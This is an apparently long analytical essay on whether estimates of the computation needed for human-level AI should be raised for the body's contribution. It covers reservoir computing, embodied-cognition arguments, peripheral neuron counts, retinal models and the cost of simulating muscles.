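Müller and Hoffmann and Miłkowski all accept that one kind of body computes. In physical reservoir computing, an engineer uses an object's motion as part of a calculation:

1. A motor turns the input signal into movement, for example by swinging one end of a soft arm.
2. The arm bends and wobbles. It takes time to settle, so its shape depends on recent inputs as well as the present one, and it combines them in complicated, nonlinear ways.
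3. Sensors along the arm measure how much each part is bending.
4. A computer multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

With ten sensors, the output is

o = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

where each s is a sensor reading and each w is a weight. To train the system, the engineer runs it on inputs with known answers and finds the weights that bring the output closest to those answers. This is ordinary linear regression, and the arm itself stays as it is. A weighted sum of present readings can't remember earlier inputs or multiply inputs together. If a task requires either and the system succeeds, the arm must have contributed it.

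Nakajima, Hauser and colleagues (2015), in *Information processing via physical soft body*, tried this with a silicone cone 45 centimetres long, inspired by an octopus arm and hanging in a tank of water. A motor swung its base from side to side, and ten bend sensors took readings about 33 times a second. The arm had to imitate five mathematical systems that researchers use as benchmarks. One of them, NARMA10, follows this rule, in which u is the input and y the output:

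y(t+1) = 0.3y(t) + 0.05y(t)[y(t) + y(t−1) + … + y(t−9)] + 1.5u(t−9)u(t) + 0.1

The last product combines the present input with the input from nine steps earlier, so the task needs both memory and multiplication.

The researchers trained the weights on 5,000 time steps and tested them on another 5,000. To measure how well the computer did without a body, they also fitted a linear formula that used only the present input. The arm did better than the formula on all five benchmarks, though only slightly on the easiest one (in one trial, the errors were 1.8e-5 for the arm and 2.3e-5 for the formula). The arm was less accurate on benchmarks that required longer memory.

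Nakajima and colleagues also compared the arm with a software reservoir of ten simulated units. The best-tuned software beat the arm on every benchmark, while software with arbitrary settings did about as well as the arm. They say the arm's computing ability comes "for free", since the arm has other uses. But it saved little computation in this experiment, because a ten-unit network running at the same pace needs only about 10,000 FLOP/s.

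Nakajima, Hauser and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Dynamics of Soft Materials for Machine Learning*, improved the same arm's performance by taking several readings from each sensor for every input. The arm then matched or beat a software network of 200 units on two benchmarks that required fairly short memory. It performed like a network of seven or eight units on a set of logical functions of recent inputs, and no better than the formula with no body on the benchmarks that required the longest memory. A forecaster therefore has no single figure for the arm's computing power to add to an estimate.

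### Newer reservoirs

Some researchers feed the result back to the motors, so the body helps control itself. Nakajima, Li and colleagues (2014) did this with the silicone arm in *Exploiting short-term memory in soft body dynamics as a computational resource* and found that the arm could supply the memory for its own control task. A review, *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots* (2025), describes a four-legged robot that uses its flexible spine in a similar way.

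Another practical use is estimating a soft robot's posture. In *Towards Effective Physical Reservoir Computing with a Pneumatic Soft Robot*, Hebbal Manjunath, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the air pressure in five pouches along an inflatable fabric arm to estimate how far the arm was bending. They ran 36 trials, half with the pouches sealed off from each other and half with air flowing freely between them. On their error score, zero is perfect and one is no better than always guessing the average angle.

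The median error was 0.842 with connected pouches and 0.148 with sealed ones. When air could flow between the pouches, their pressures rose and fell almost together, so five sensors provided little more information than one. With sealed pouches, two well-placed sensors gave most of the benefit and three gave nearly all of it. Inflating the connected pouches to the highest pressure raised the median error to 1.002, which means the arm's motion was of no use to the estimator.

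The sealed arm clearly provides useful information, but the computer supplies part of the memory by storing the last 0.2 seconds of readings. The arm also helps solve a problem that its own softness creates, since one sensor on the joint could measure the angle of a rigid, hinged arm.

### Whether animals compute this way

Human tissue can serve as a reservoir. Kobayashi (2023), in *Information processing via human soft tissue*, asked ten people to bend their wrists back and forth while an ultrasound scanner filmed their forearm muscles. A computer tracked points in the moving muscle and fitted a weighted sum of their positions to the same family of benchmarks. On every benchmark, this sum outperformed a formula that used only the current wrist angle. *IEEE Access* published the work in 2025. In Osaka University's *Humans as hardware*, Kobayashi suggests that wearable devices could one day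 offload calculations to their wearers' tissue.

The formula Kobayashi used for comparison has no memory, so beating it shows only that muscle keeps some trace of recent movement. A program that stored a few earlier wrist angles would have been a harder test. The experiment also relied on an ultrasound scanner and a trained computer to read the muscle. Kobayashi notes that the delays in some of the tasks, about 50 to 150 milliseconds, are similar to those in human reflexes and voluntary responses. The nervous system could therefore use muscle this way, but nobody has shown that it does.

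Seoane (2018), in *Evolutionary aspects of Reservoir Computing*, looked for signs of reservoir computing in living things and concluded that it was "either scarce or elusive". It doesn't much resemble the best-understood parts of motor control, which include the brain areas that plan movement, the circuits that time an animal's steps, and reflexes. Seoane allows that bodies may work as reservoirs without anyone having noticed. He also speculates that evolution tends to replace reservoirs with specialised circuits as animals grow larger and their tasks become more specific.

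Some of the better evidence for reservoir computing comes from inside the brain. In ferrets, a simple weighted sum of signals from four to ten neurons in the hearing area of the cortex can recover complicated features of a sound. If that is reservoir computing, the synapse count already includes it. Octopuses are also inconclusive evidence for computation in the body, because their arms have plenty of ordinary neural tissue to compute with. Seoane gives them about 50 million neurons in the central brain and 300 million in the rest of the nervous system.

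Müller and Hoffmann call human-sized bodies "very slow and noisy" as computers, and add that such bodies must do other things at the same time. On this evidence, literal computation by muscles and skin gives a forecaster little reason to raise a brain-based estimate.

### Replacement cost

Even if Müller and Hoffmann are right about every case in their table, and a steam engine's governor computes nothing, an engineer who removes the governor still has to supply a computer to do its job. A robot without a cricket's ear likewise needs a computer to do the ear's job. Whether a body part computes is therefore a different question from how much computation a machine needs without it.

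The replacement cost of a body part, or of something in the surroundings, is the extra computation that an artificial system needs to get the same result without it:

replacement cost = compute needed without the part − compute needed with the part

Both amounts are for the same task, done equally well. A rough figure for the cricket's ear is 4e5 FLOP/s, because a microphone that covers sounds up to 20 kHz has to take at least 40,000 samples a second, and a simple digital filter uses about nine operations on each. Miłkowski and someone who thinks the ear computes would get the same figure.

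The sceptics accept most of what this definition requires. Müller and Hoffmann agree that a better body can simplify a controller and that engineers can measure the difference. Miłkowski grants that extra computing power could in principle make up for a missing body part, but he doesn't think real animals could do this. That limitation matters less for AI, since a data centre isn't limited by the size of a skull or the energy an animal gets from food.

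The amount of computation needed to replace what a body contributes depends on the controller as well as the body. *Simple or complex bodies?* (Hoffmann and Müller, 2017) describes a study in which Rückert and Neumann simulated a four-link pendulum that had to keep its balance when disturbed. They varied the links' lengths and the joints' friction and stiffness, and trained a new controller for each version. Some bodies needed only simple controllers, but the best body depended on the type of controller. More complex controllers also performed much better across the different bodies, so a better controller could make up for some of what a body lacked.

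Replacing a soft arm with a rigid one may also reduce the computation a robot needs, at least for tasks that don't require softness. Control engineers prefer bodies that respond in simple, predictable ways, and Hoffmann and Müller call human-like bodies "a nightmare" for them. The gecko's foot has no computational equivalent, because no amount of computation will hold an ordinary foot to a wall.

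Once the question is how much computation it would take to replace what the body does, defenders of the brain-based estimate have to do more than show that tendons don't compute. They have to argue that the amount is small for the tasks that matter, or that developers can avoid the extra computation by giving machines suitable bodies. People who argue for a higher estimate have to show that the amount is large, which calling the body a computer doesn't do. Engineers can test either claim by building the system with and without the body part, using a good controller each time. A needlessly general controller, like the one behind the figure of 1e14 neurons for a walking robot, would make almost any body look indispensable.

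## The case that thinking depends on having a body

The idea of a replacement cost assumes that some amount of computation could stand in for a missing body part. Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its dealings with the world, doubt that this works for the body as a whole. They make at least three separate claims:

- **The body shapes human concepts.** A creature with a different body would sort the world into different categories.
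- **A mind must have had a body to acquire meaning.** Words mean something to a system only if it has at some time sensed or acted on the things they stand for.
- **A mind must have a body now.** Thinking consists partly of continuing to sense and move.

These claims affect a compute estimate differently. If the body only shapes human concepts, the estimate can stay as it is, because a machine could learn human concepts from text or form its own. If meaning requires a history of sensing and acting, developers must provide a real or simulated body during training, but might run the finished system without it. If a system needs a body whenever it thinks, no number of FLOP/s is enough by itself.

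### Brooks and the world as its own model

Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, used a camera to build a symbolic description of its room, planned its actions from the description, and then moved. Some tasks took it days. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this was the wrong design. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. He found that robots built this way had little need for an internal description, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date, and a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

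His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans. The programs for its different behaviours did not send each other messages. One program drove the robot until its arm lined up with a can. The arm's program monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert therefore needed no stored plan, and it would also take a can that a person put in its hand.

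Brooks also argued from evolution that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can sense and move in a changing world. His evidence was that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. The dates fit Moravec's paradox, but they don't show that a machine has to master movement first. Brooks considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and engineers can start with them, and replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than his. That is a reasonable argument about the robots of 1990, but it doesn't apply to systems that never have to move.

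Sensing the world also can't help with thoughts about things that aren't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* entry gives the examples of imagining a unicorn and working out what would happen if you sawed through a tree in a certain direction. The historical study *Intelligence without Representation* quotes Brooks later denying that he had ruled out all internal models, and his robot Toto built a map of landmarks. His robots are good evidence that sensing can replace some internal modelling, but not that thinking needs a body.

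### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words the learner doesn't understand. An adult might manage it, as codebreakers do, by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Someone with no first language would have nowhere to start, and Harnad adds that access to everything ever written in Chinese wouldn't help.

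Harnad thinks the solution is to connect some words directly to the senses. A child sees horses, learns to tell them from mules and donkeys, and attaches a name to them. The child learns "stripes" in a similar way. The word "zebra" can then mean a horse with stripes, and a child who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Once a basic set of words is connected to the senses, definitions can connect the rest of the language. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the basic set from sensory data paired with names.

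Harnad's requirement calls for less than a whole body. He set motor skills aside in a footnote, expecting a similar account to work for them, so a network with a camera and labelled examples would meet part of the requirement. His full test is harder because a machine must deal with objects as competently as a person can and also converse like one.

In another footnote, he restricts the problem to models of the mind. If symbols alone produce all the performance AI researchers want, he sees no reason to require that the symbols mean anything to the machine. But he expected ungrounded programs to make mistakes that revealed the lack of grounding. A program might answer questions about a scene sensibly, then fail to infer that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room.

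ChatGPT surprised Harnad. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he still denies that it understands anything, but also says that nobody understands how it does what it does. He suspects that regularities in very large amounts of language partly make up for its lack of direct contact with the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because any grounding they have comes from people. For a forecaster, that kind of grounding may be good enough. If the people who wrote the training text have already seen and touched the things they describe, a model may not need to repeat all of that experience.

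### The enactive view

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Thompson and Rosch argue that a perceiver's body and surroundings together determine what there is to perceive. They call this approach "enactive". In their account, perception consists of action guided by the senses, and thinking grows out of recurring patterns of sensing and moving. They reject both the idea that the mind's job is to recover ready-made properties of the world and the idea that the mind projects a world of its own.

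Their main example is colour. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay studied more than ninety languages and found at most eleven basic colour categories. Speakers disagreed about where a category ended but almost always agreed on its best example. The Dani of New Guinea had only two basic colour words, yet Rosch found that they remembered the best examples of red or blue more easily than in-between shades. This suggests that human eyes and brains fix the centres of the categories. Language also has some effect, since English speakers exaggerate the difference between shades near the boundary of green and blue, while speakers of Tarahumara, which has one word for both, do not. These studies are good evidence that the body shapes concepts, but they don't show that a system without eyes can't learn them.

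Varela and colleagues also describe an experiment by Held and Hein on kittens that lived in darkness except during controlled sessions in the light. In these sessions, some kittens walked around in harnesses, each pulling another kitten in a basket, so both saw much the same things. After a few weeks, the walkers behaved normally, but the passengers bumped into objects and fell over edges. The passengers evidently couldn't learn to guide their movements by sight just by watching. They may still have seen well, because bumping and falling are failures of movement.

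Paul Bach-y-Rita designed a device for blind people that turned a video camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. People who moved the camera themselves began, after a few hours, to perceive objects in front of them instead of sensations on their skin. Without that control, the patterns had no visual content. A program can also decide where to point a camera, so this result supports the need for action more than the need for an animal's body.

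The claim that a mind must have a body is now closest to the enactivist tradition. Thompson (2025) still holds in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* that a living being's activity brings forth a world and not just an experience of one. An obvious objection is that people can think while lying still, and even severely paralysed people can reason. An enactivist can reply that these people still have living bodies to regulate. That may be true, but it means no human case could separate thinking from having a body.

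### Do people use their muscles to understand words?

If the body shapes concepts, understanding a sentence about an action might involve the parts of the brain that control that action. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked 35 people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from themselves. People responded faster when the movement matched the action in the sentence, such as moving a hand towards themselves after "Art handed you the pen". The effect was 155 milliseconds, against an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds.

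Many researchers built on this result, but it has not replicated well. Papesh later tried to produce the effect in nine experiments and failed in eight. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, then tested a version of it in 18 laboratories, with both of the original researchers taking part. The 1,278 participants who remained after exclusions each listened to 80 sentences, half of them nonsense, while holding down a key on a keyboard turned sideways. If a sentence made sense, they released the key and pressed another nearer to or farther from their body, depending on the colour of a square on the screen.

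The team had decided in advance that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers in the field, points out that the procedure was complicated and that the results in almost every laboratory had two peaks, one showing the expected effect and the other its opposite. This is a weak defence unless the theory can predict who will show which effect. Even a real effect might mean little because, as *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes, people could be reacting to a sentence's last words, such as "to you".

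Other evidence gives more support to the idea that thinking depends on having a body. Reading "kick" activates brain areas that control kicking, though the psychologists Mahon and Caramazza argue that this activity may be a by-product of understanding the word rather than part of it. That explanation works less well for studies in which magnetic stimulation of motor areas affected people's understanding of action words. Edmiston and Lupyan found that visual interference made people worse at answering whether a swan has a beak but not whether it lays eggs. People probably use their sensory systems to recall some facts, but this doesn't show that a machine would have to.

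### What blind people know about appearance

Studies of people blind from birth test more directly whether someone can learn about the world from language without the relevant sense. Kim and colleagues compared how blind and sighted people categorised animals by colour, size, height, shape and texture. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that the two groups were similar overall but differed in detail. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

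In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables. But they didn't treat colour as a natural way to organise these foods, and didn't use it when the researchers asked them to sort the foods into groups.

How much blind and sighted people's concepts differ depends on the subject. Blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgments of how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. They agree less about animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found the weakest agreement for birds, but blind people's brains still had specialised responses to living things. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people gestured relatively less often than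 sighted people for animals and for objects too large or fixed to handle, but the groups didn't differ for objects they could handle.

Language can evidently supply much of what people usually learn by seeing, though it leaves gaps in the details. These results don't show that language could replace every sense at once. Blind people can still touch, hear and move around, so they already know what "rough" means when someone describes a rhino's skin that way. A model trained only on text has no such experience.

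### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept Harnad's point that symbols need grounding but argue that intelligence does not require a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings tied to something outside the symbols, and embodiment as physical presence in the world. A program that works with files and websites could therefore have grounding without embodiment. Etzioni had already proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for studying intelligent agents in *Intelligence without Robots*, his reply to Brooks.

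Ma and Narayanan draw on five existing definitions of intelligence to argue that a system is intelligent if it has four properties:

- **Motivation.** An agent must be able to rank situations as better or worse, which requires a link to something outside its symbols. Living things are motivated to survive, but Ma and Narayanan treat survival as just one difficult, long-term goal. A digital agent could have other goals.
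- **Prediction.** This needs no grounding at all. Language models predict text well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation.
- **Understanding of causality.** An agent learns what causes what by acting and observing the results. The environment has to follow consistent rules, but it can be digital.
- **Learning from experience.** An agent needs feedback on which results are good and a way to get more of them. Programs have learned to play Go and discovered new algorithms this way without bodies.

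Supporters of embodiment put so much weight on action that causality is the property to test. Suppose a software agent deletes a line from a program, sees the program crash, then restores the line and sees the program run again. The agent has changed one thing and observed the effect, as a child does by pushing a cup off a table. A physical body would add nothing to this lesson, so Ma and Narayanan are right that causal learning doesn't require one. But the agent can't use what it learned about software to judge how firmly to hold a cup.

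They may even overstate the need to act. Text contains many reports of other people's experiments, and a reader can learn from one that a drug lowers blood pressure without giving the drug to anyone. If a model can learn causes from such reports, it needs less interaction, which would strengthen their case against needing a body.

Their conclusion depends heavily on what they count as intelligence. They exclude physical intuition, such as a sense of how objects fall or how to grasp them, because they argue that an agent in a digital environment doesn't need it. But their imagined agent, which earns money online, relies on a cooperative human for the parts of the job that need a body, such as transferring the money and getting past checks designed to block bots.

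They also concede that learning physical intuition without a body would be "extremely inefficient" and that embodied experience may be the only practical way to learn it. This matters for forecasting because a body might be unnecessary in principle and still make a very large difference to the cost of training.

### World models that start with action

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers are building embodied AI in the wrong order, or at least in the opposite order to nature. A world model, in the paper's sense, keeps track of things an agent can't directly observe and predicts how they will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. Children acquire such models by dealing with objects and people, and then attach words to them. For example, a child has handled things that break before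 learning the word "fragile". Developers of many robot foundation models (large models that output robot movements) start with a language model and add vision and movement later.

The best evidence in the paper comes from the brain's navigation system. When a rat explores, some cells fire at one place and others at regularly spaced points that form a grid. Cells in the same areas also respond when a rat holds down a lever to change a sound's pitch and lets go at a target pitch. Brain scans of people comparing fictional characters by competence and popularity show a grid-like pattern too. The brain seems to reuse its navigation system when it thinks about other things.

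The argument that thinking depends on having a body explains how human thought may have developed, but it doesn't show that a machine's must develop the same way. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves note that grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has any experience of navigating, and that action then adjusts this activity to fit the world. An animal therefore inherits part of its world model instead of learning it by moving around. If evolution can supply that part in advance, training a machine on data from people might too.

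They say they don't know which features of biological learning are essential, and they accept that passive and active learning might produce similar representations of some subjects, such as space. Their argument is stronger as advice for building robots than as evidence of a limit on what models without bodies can learn.

### What the claims predict about AI

Each of the three embodiment claims leads to a prediction that researchers can check:

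| Claim | What to expect from AI if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The body shapes human concepts | Text-trained models share most human knowledge but differ from people in details that come from seeing, touching and moving | Text-trained models match people as closely on sensory details as on everything else |
| A mind must have had a body to acquire meaning | Models that have never sensed or acted fail at unfamiliar problems in ways people wouldn't, and more text doesn't fix it | Such models solve unfamiliar problems reliably, including problems about physical objects |
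| A mind must have a body now | A model loses its general ability to reason when its developers disconnect it from sensors and motors | The model reasons just as well after they disconnect it |

Models that also train on images or use software tools are a less clean test of whether meaning requires a body, because they have some contact with the world beyond text. Their success would fit Ma and Narayanan's view, and perhaps Harnad's 1990 account too, since the meaning of his basic set of words depended more on having senses than on having limbs.

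Someone could also accept Harnad's argument about meaning and still expect no difference in performance, as his footnote allows. A machine might then write software and review papers as well as a person without understanding what the words mean. That lack of understanding wouldn't change Carlsmith's estimate, which concerns only whether a machine can do the tasks.

The two 2026 papers suggest a more practical comparison between robots that learn by acting before they learn language and robots built on language models. If Pezzulo and colleagues are right about the order of learning, the robots that act first should eventually handle fragile objects and unfamiliar homes better, or need less data to do it. Either result would be consistent with Ma and Narayanan's argument, because they allow that a body may be the most efficient way to learn about the physical world.

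## How much computation outside the brain would have to be added

Nerve cells outside the brain and the mechanical body of muscle, tendon and bone could both do work that a machine would have to replace. The nerve cells process signals much as the brain's cells do, and the synapse-counting method works for them too. The computation needed to simulate a body in real time is a rough upper limit on the computation needed to replace its mechanics, because a machine that can run that simulation can work out how the body would have moved.

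### Nerve cells outside the brain

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) gives the count by region. The largest groups of neurons outside the brain are in the gut, the spinal cord and the eyes.

The gut has its own nervous system, which can push food along without any signal from the brain. *How big is the little brain in the gut?* gives the first comprehensive count of its cells. Stained samples from the whole digestive tract showed about 22,000 neurons per square centimetre in one layer of the human gut wall and 16,000 in another. Scaling these densities up using published figures for the size of the gut gives 168 million neurons, a rough total because the densities varied a good deal. The study also reports that the spinal cord has a comparable number. Higher figures for the gut are common, and the review *Beyond the Microbiota*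 gives 400 to 600 million, but *How big is the little brain in the gut?* says that many commonly quoted numbers are anecdotal.

Each retina has about 100 million light-sensing cells, according to *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems*. Carlsmith counts tens of millions of other retinal neurons, so 150 million cells per eye is a reasonable allowance.

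| Location | Neurons (millions) | Compared with the brain's 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two retinas | 300 | 0.3% |
| Spinal cord | 168 | 0.2% |
| Gut | 168 | 0.2% |
| Total | 636 | 0.7% |
| Total with the gut at 600 million | 1,068 | 1.2% |

This leaves out smaller clusters, such as the sensory cells beside the spine, which would have to number in the hundreds of millions to make a significant difference. The share of neurons outside the brain varies between animals. By Seoane's figures, an octopus has six times as many neurons outside its central brain as inside it, so a brain-only estimate would miss most of its neurons.

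To turn the human total into FLOP/s, assume that these cells are like the brain's, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Then 636 million cells need between 6e10 and 6e14 FLOP/s. That is 0.6% of the brain's 1e13 to 1e17 at both ends of the range. (The percentage is slightly lower than in the table because Carlsmith rounds the brain up to 1e11 neurons.)

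The cells aren't all alike, and the assumption is most likely to be too low for the spinal cord, because the neurons that drive muscles can fire much faster than once a second. If every neuron in the spinal cord were ten times as active as the average brain cell, the cord would add about 2% instead of 0.2%. To double the estimate, cells outside the brain would each have to do, on average, about 135 times as much computation as cells inside it.

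A small group of neurons can be essential and still add little to a compute estimate. The brain has only about a billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, for example, and nobody survives without the ones that control breathing. But the estimate depends on the number of cells and the computation needed to model each one, which is no higher for essential cells. Most of the gut's neurons are also irrelevant to AI, because an AI doesn't need to digest food.

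### Is the retina much more expensive than it looks?

The retina is the item most likely to overturn this result. It has few cells, but scientists have studied it closely enough to try to reproduce what it does, and some of their models need far more computation than one would estimate by counting its synapses.

Synapse counts are hard to use for the retina because many of its cells release their chemical signals continuously instead of in spikes, so counting operations per spike doesn't work for them. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about 1 billion synapses per retina. Updating each synapse every millisecond, at one operation per update, would take 1e12 FLOP/s per eye. Moravec's estimate from robot vision was a thousand times lower, at 1e9.

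Estimates based on neural networks fitted to recordings are even higher. Researchers show an animal's retina a film, record the spikes of its ganglion cells (the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve), and train a network to predict those spikes from the film. Carlsmith calculated how much computation two such networks require.

The first, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, has three layers and predicts the responses of salamander retinal cells to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, and the retina's own variability limits any model to about 0.8. It needs about 20 billion FLOP for each second of film, mostly for the first layer, which processes the image for all the cells at once. With 2,500 cells on one network, the total comes to about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. The human optic nerve carries signals from about a million ganglion cells, so a whole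 retina would need about 1e13 FLOP/s.

Batty and colleagues trained the second network on cells from primates, which are a better guide to humans. The network captured around 80% of the variation that a model could explain. It uses about 1e5 FLOP for each 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 1e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how many cells could share it, so he assigned the whole network to one cell, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s per retina.

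Scaling these two results up to a whole brain by the rules Carlsmith applied to Moravec's figure gives the range of 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

He has several reasons for calling this weak evidence:

- The result depends heavily on how many cells share a network. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, and at that number the salamander network costs about 2e9 FLOP/s per cell, which is 200 times the figure he used.
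- The size of each network reflects choices its designers made, such as the dimensions of the input image. Nobody has shown that a smaller network would fail.
- He finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would raise the figure ten thousand or a hundred thousand times.
- An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 sorts colour pictures into a thousand categories with roughly human accuracy. Running it ten times a second takes about 1e10 FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network needs for a small black-and-white image.

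The classifier is the most persuasive of these for a forecaster. Its input is raw pixels, so its computation must include whatever retinal processing its task requires. Predicting a retina's spikes is a different and possibly much harder task than replacing the retina. Carlsmith makes the same point when discussing neurons, noting that forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane can do what a supercomputer does.

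The networks could also be too small. They handle a narrow range of scenes, they don't adapt to changing light, and they treat each cell separately even though neighbouring cells' responses are related. The rest of the brain may need more computation per cell than the retina does, because its cells are more densely connected and change more with learning.

Even if the models that need the most computation are right, they don't make the body a large part of the total. If retinal cells take that much computation to model, brain cells probably do too, and the brain is at least a thousand times larger than a retina by every measure Carlsmith used. Two retinas are then at most 0.2% of the total. The share looks larger when a high estimate for the retina is compared with a low one for the brain. At 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s each, two retinas would come to between 2% and 20% of a 1e15 FLOP/s brain, and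 would exceed a 1e13 FLOP/s brain. The fitted networks are therefore a reason to worry that the brain-only estimate is too low, but they give very little reason to add a correction for the eyes.

### What it costs to simulate a body

Engineers routinely simulate muscles, tendons and bones, which have no synapses to count. *DiffNeuSim* (2026) describes a simulator of the full human body that calculates, at each step, how strongly each muscle is active, how much force the muscle and its tendon produce, and how the skeleton moves under those forces and its contact with the ground. Running 4,096 bodies at once on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, it completed 880,000 steps per second, which amounted to 8,800 seconds of simulated time across all the bodies for every second of real time.

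The card can do at most about 8e13 FLOP/s. Dividing that by 8,800 gives roughly 1e10 FLOP/s to simulate one body in real time, and the true figure is lower because programs rarely reach a card's peak speed. If the brain takes 1e15 FLOP/s, simulating the body adds about 0.001%.

That figure is so low because the simulator leaves out nearly everything about a muscle. It uses a Hill-type model, which treats the whole muscle as a single source of force. Simulating the enormous number of protein molecules that pull on one another in a real muscle would be impractical. But the skeleton responds only to the total force at each tendon, so a model that gets this force right can ignore the molecules. The synapse-counting method leaves out most of a neuron's chemistry for the same reason.

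Some researchers do model muscle in more detail. *VolMusCo* (2026) treats each muscle as a solid that changes shape as the skeleton moves, and divides it into tetrahedra. The researchers set up the model with 82,360 tetrahedra per body, then ran a coarser version with 2,556 that kept each muscle's overall volume, fibre direction and tendon path.

The amount of computation needed depends more on the software than on the biology. *Converting Biomechanical Models from OpenSim to MuJoCo* (2020) compared two popular simulators on the same arm movements. A run took 15.5 seconds on average in OpenSim and 0.025 seconds in MuJoCo, a difference of about 600 times. The simulated movements diverged when both simulators received identical muscle signals, but small corrections to the signals removed almost all of the difference. A controller that senses where its limbs are constantly makes corrections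 like these, so it probably doesn't need an exact simulation. If the full-body figure were 600 times too low, simulating a body would take 6e12 FLOP/s, which is still less than 1% of 1e15.

Adding muscles to an ordinary robot simulation also takes little computation. *Learning to Control Emulated Muscles in Real Robots* (2024) compared a simulated robot with 8 motors under a standard controller to one with 16 muscles, and the motor version ran only 30% faster. A whole human body is harder to simulate. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) attributes this to joints that constrain one another, as the shoulder blade and upper arm do, and to contact that can occur anywhere on the body. Its simulation had to recalculate the physics every 2 milliseconds to stay stable.

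*Beyond Kinematics* (2026) reports that two of the leading simulators reproduce human movement impressively, but that it is still unclear how well they predict which muscles a person would use. These simulators also mostly model a body on solid ground. Water, cloth and soft objects are harder to simulate, so the computation needed to simulate someone swimming or folding laundry could be well above 1e10.

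### Robots don't have to simulate themselves

A real robot needs hardly any of this computation, because it has to compute only what its body doesn't provide. When it lifts its foot, gravity and momentum act on its leg whether or not anything calculates them.

In the emulated-muscle study, the researchers also ran their muscle model on a physical robot with ordinary motors. About 500 times a second, a program calculated the force that muscles would have produced and told the motors to produce it. This software gave the robot something like a muscle's springiness. Doing the same for 700 muscles, with a generous 1,000 operations per muscle per update, would take only about 4e8 FLOP/s, which a phone could handle.

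A program like this can't replace everything a muscle does. A muscle resists the instant something stretches it, whereas a motor responds only at the next update, 2 milliseconds later. If the motor is too weak or too slow to produce the required force, more computation won't help.

A robot might still simulate itself to plan, for instance by testing different ways of catching a falling cup before moving. Simulating 1,000 possible futures at once would take about 1e13 FLOP/s, or 1% of 1e15. People also anticipate the results of their movements, and the brain-only estimate already includes whatever neurons they use for this.

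### More computation or less

So far these figures show what a body's contribution would cost to replace. They don't show that anyone should add that cost to 1e15.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* emphasises that brains and bodies evolved together. The essay describes a video of a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. Water swirling off the rock bends the trout's flexible body in a way that pushes it forward. A living trout with the same body needs less control to hold its place in a stream, so it can manage with a smaller brain.

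If the same is true of people, the human brain is already smaller because muscles and tendons do some of the work. An estimate based on the brain therefore needs no correction for a machine with a body as good as a person's. Adding the muscles' share to the estimate would count that work twice, because the machine's body would already do it.

A robot with a worse body may need more computation to control it. Haeufle and colleagues found that walking with idealised motors took a little over twice as much control information as walking with muscles. If controlling movement used a tenth of the brain's computation, and that part doubled, the total would rise by 10%. Both the tenth and the doubling are guesses, since nobody knows how much of the brain's computation controls movement, and information doesn't convert neatly into computation. Robots also have an advantage over people, since their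 controllers don't have to compensate for slow nerves and imprecise senses.

A system with no body may need less computation than a whole brain, because much of the brain deals with sensing and moving. Comparing humans with other apes helps estimate how much less. Herculano-Houzel notes that gorillas and orangutans are as large as people or larger, but have brains about a third of the size. If their brains follow the same scaling rules as those of other primates, they also have about a third as many neurons. So a third of a human brain is enough to run a human-sized body with a gorilla's dexterity and do all of a gorilla's thinking. Speech and fine hand movements presumably take more.

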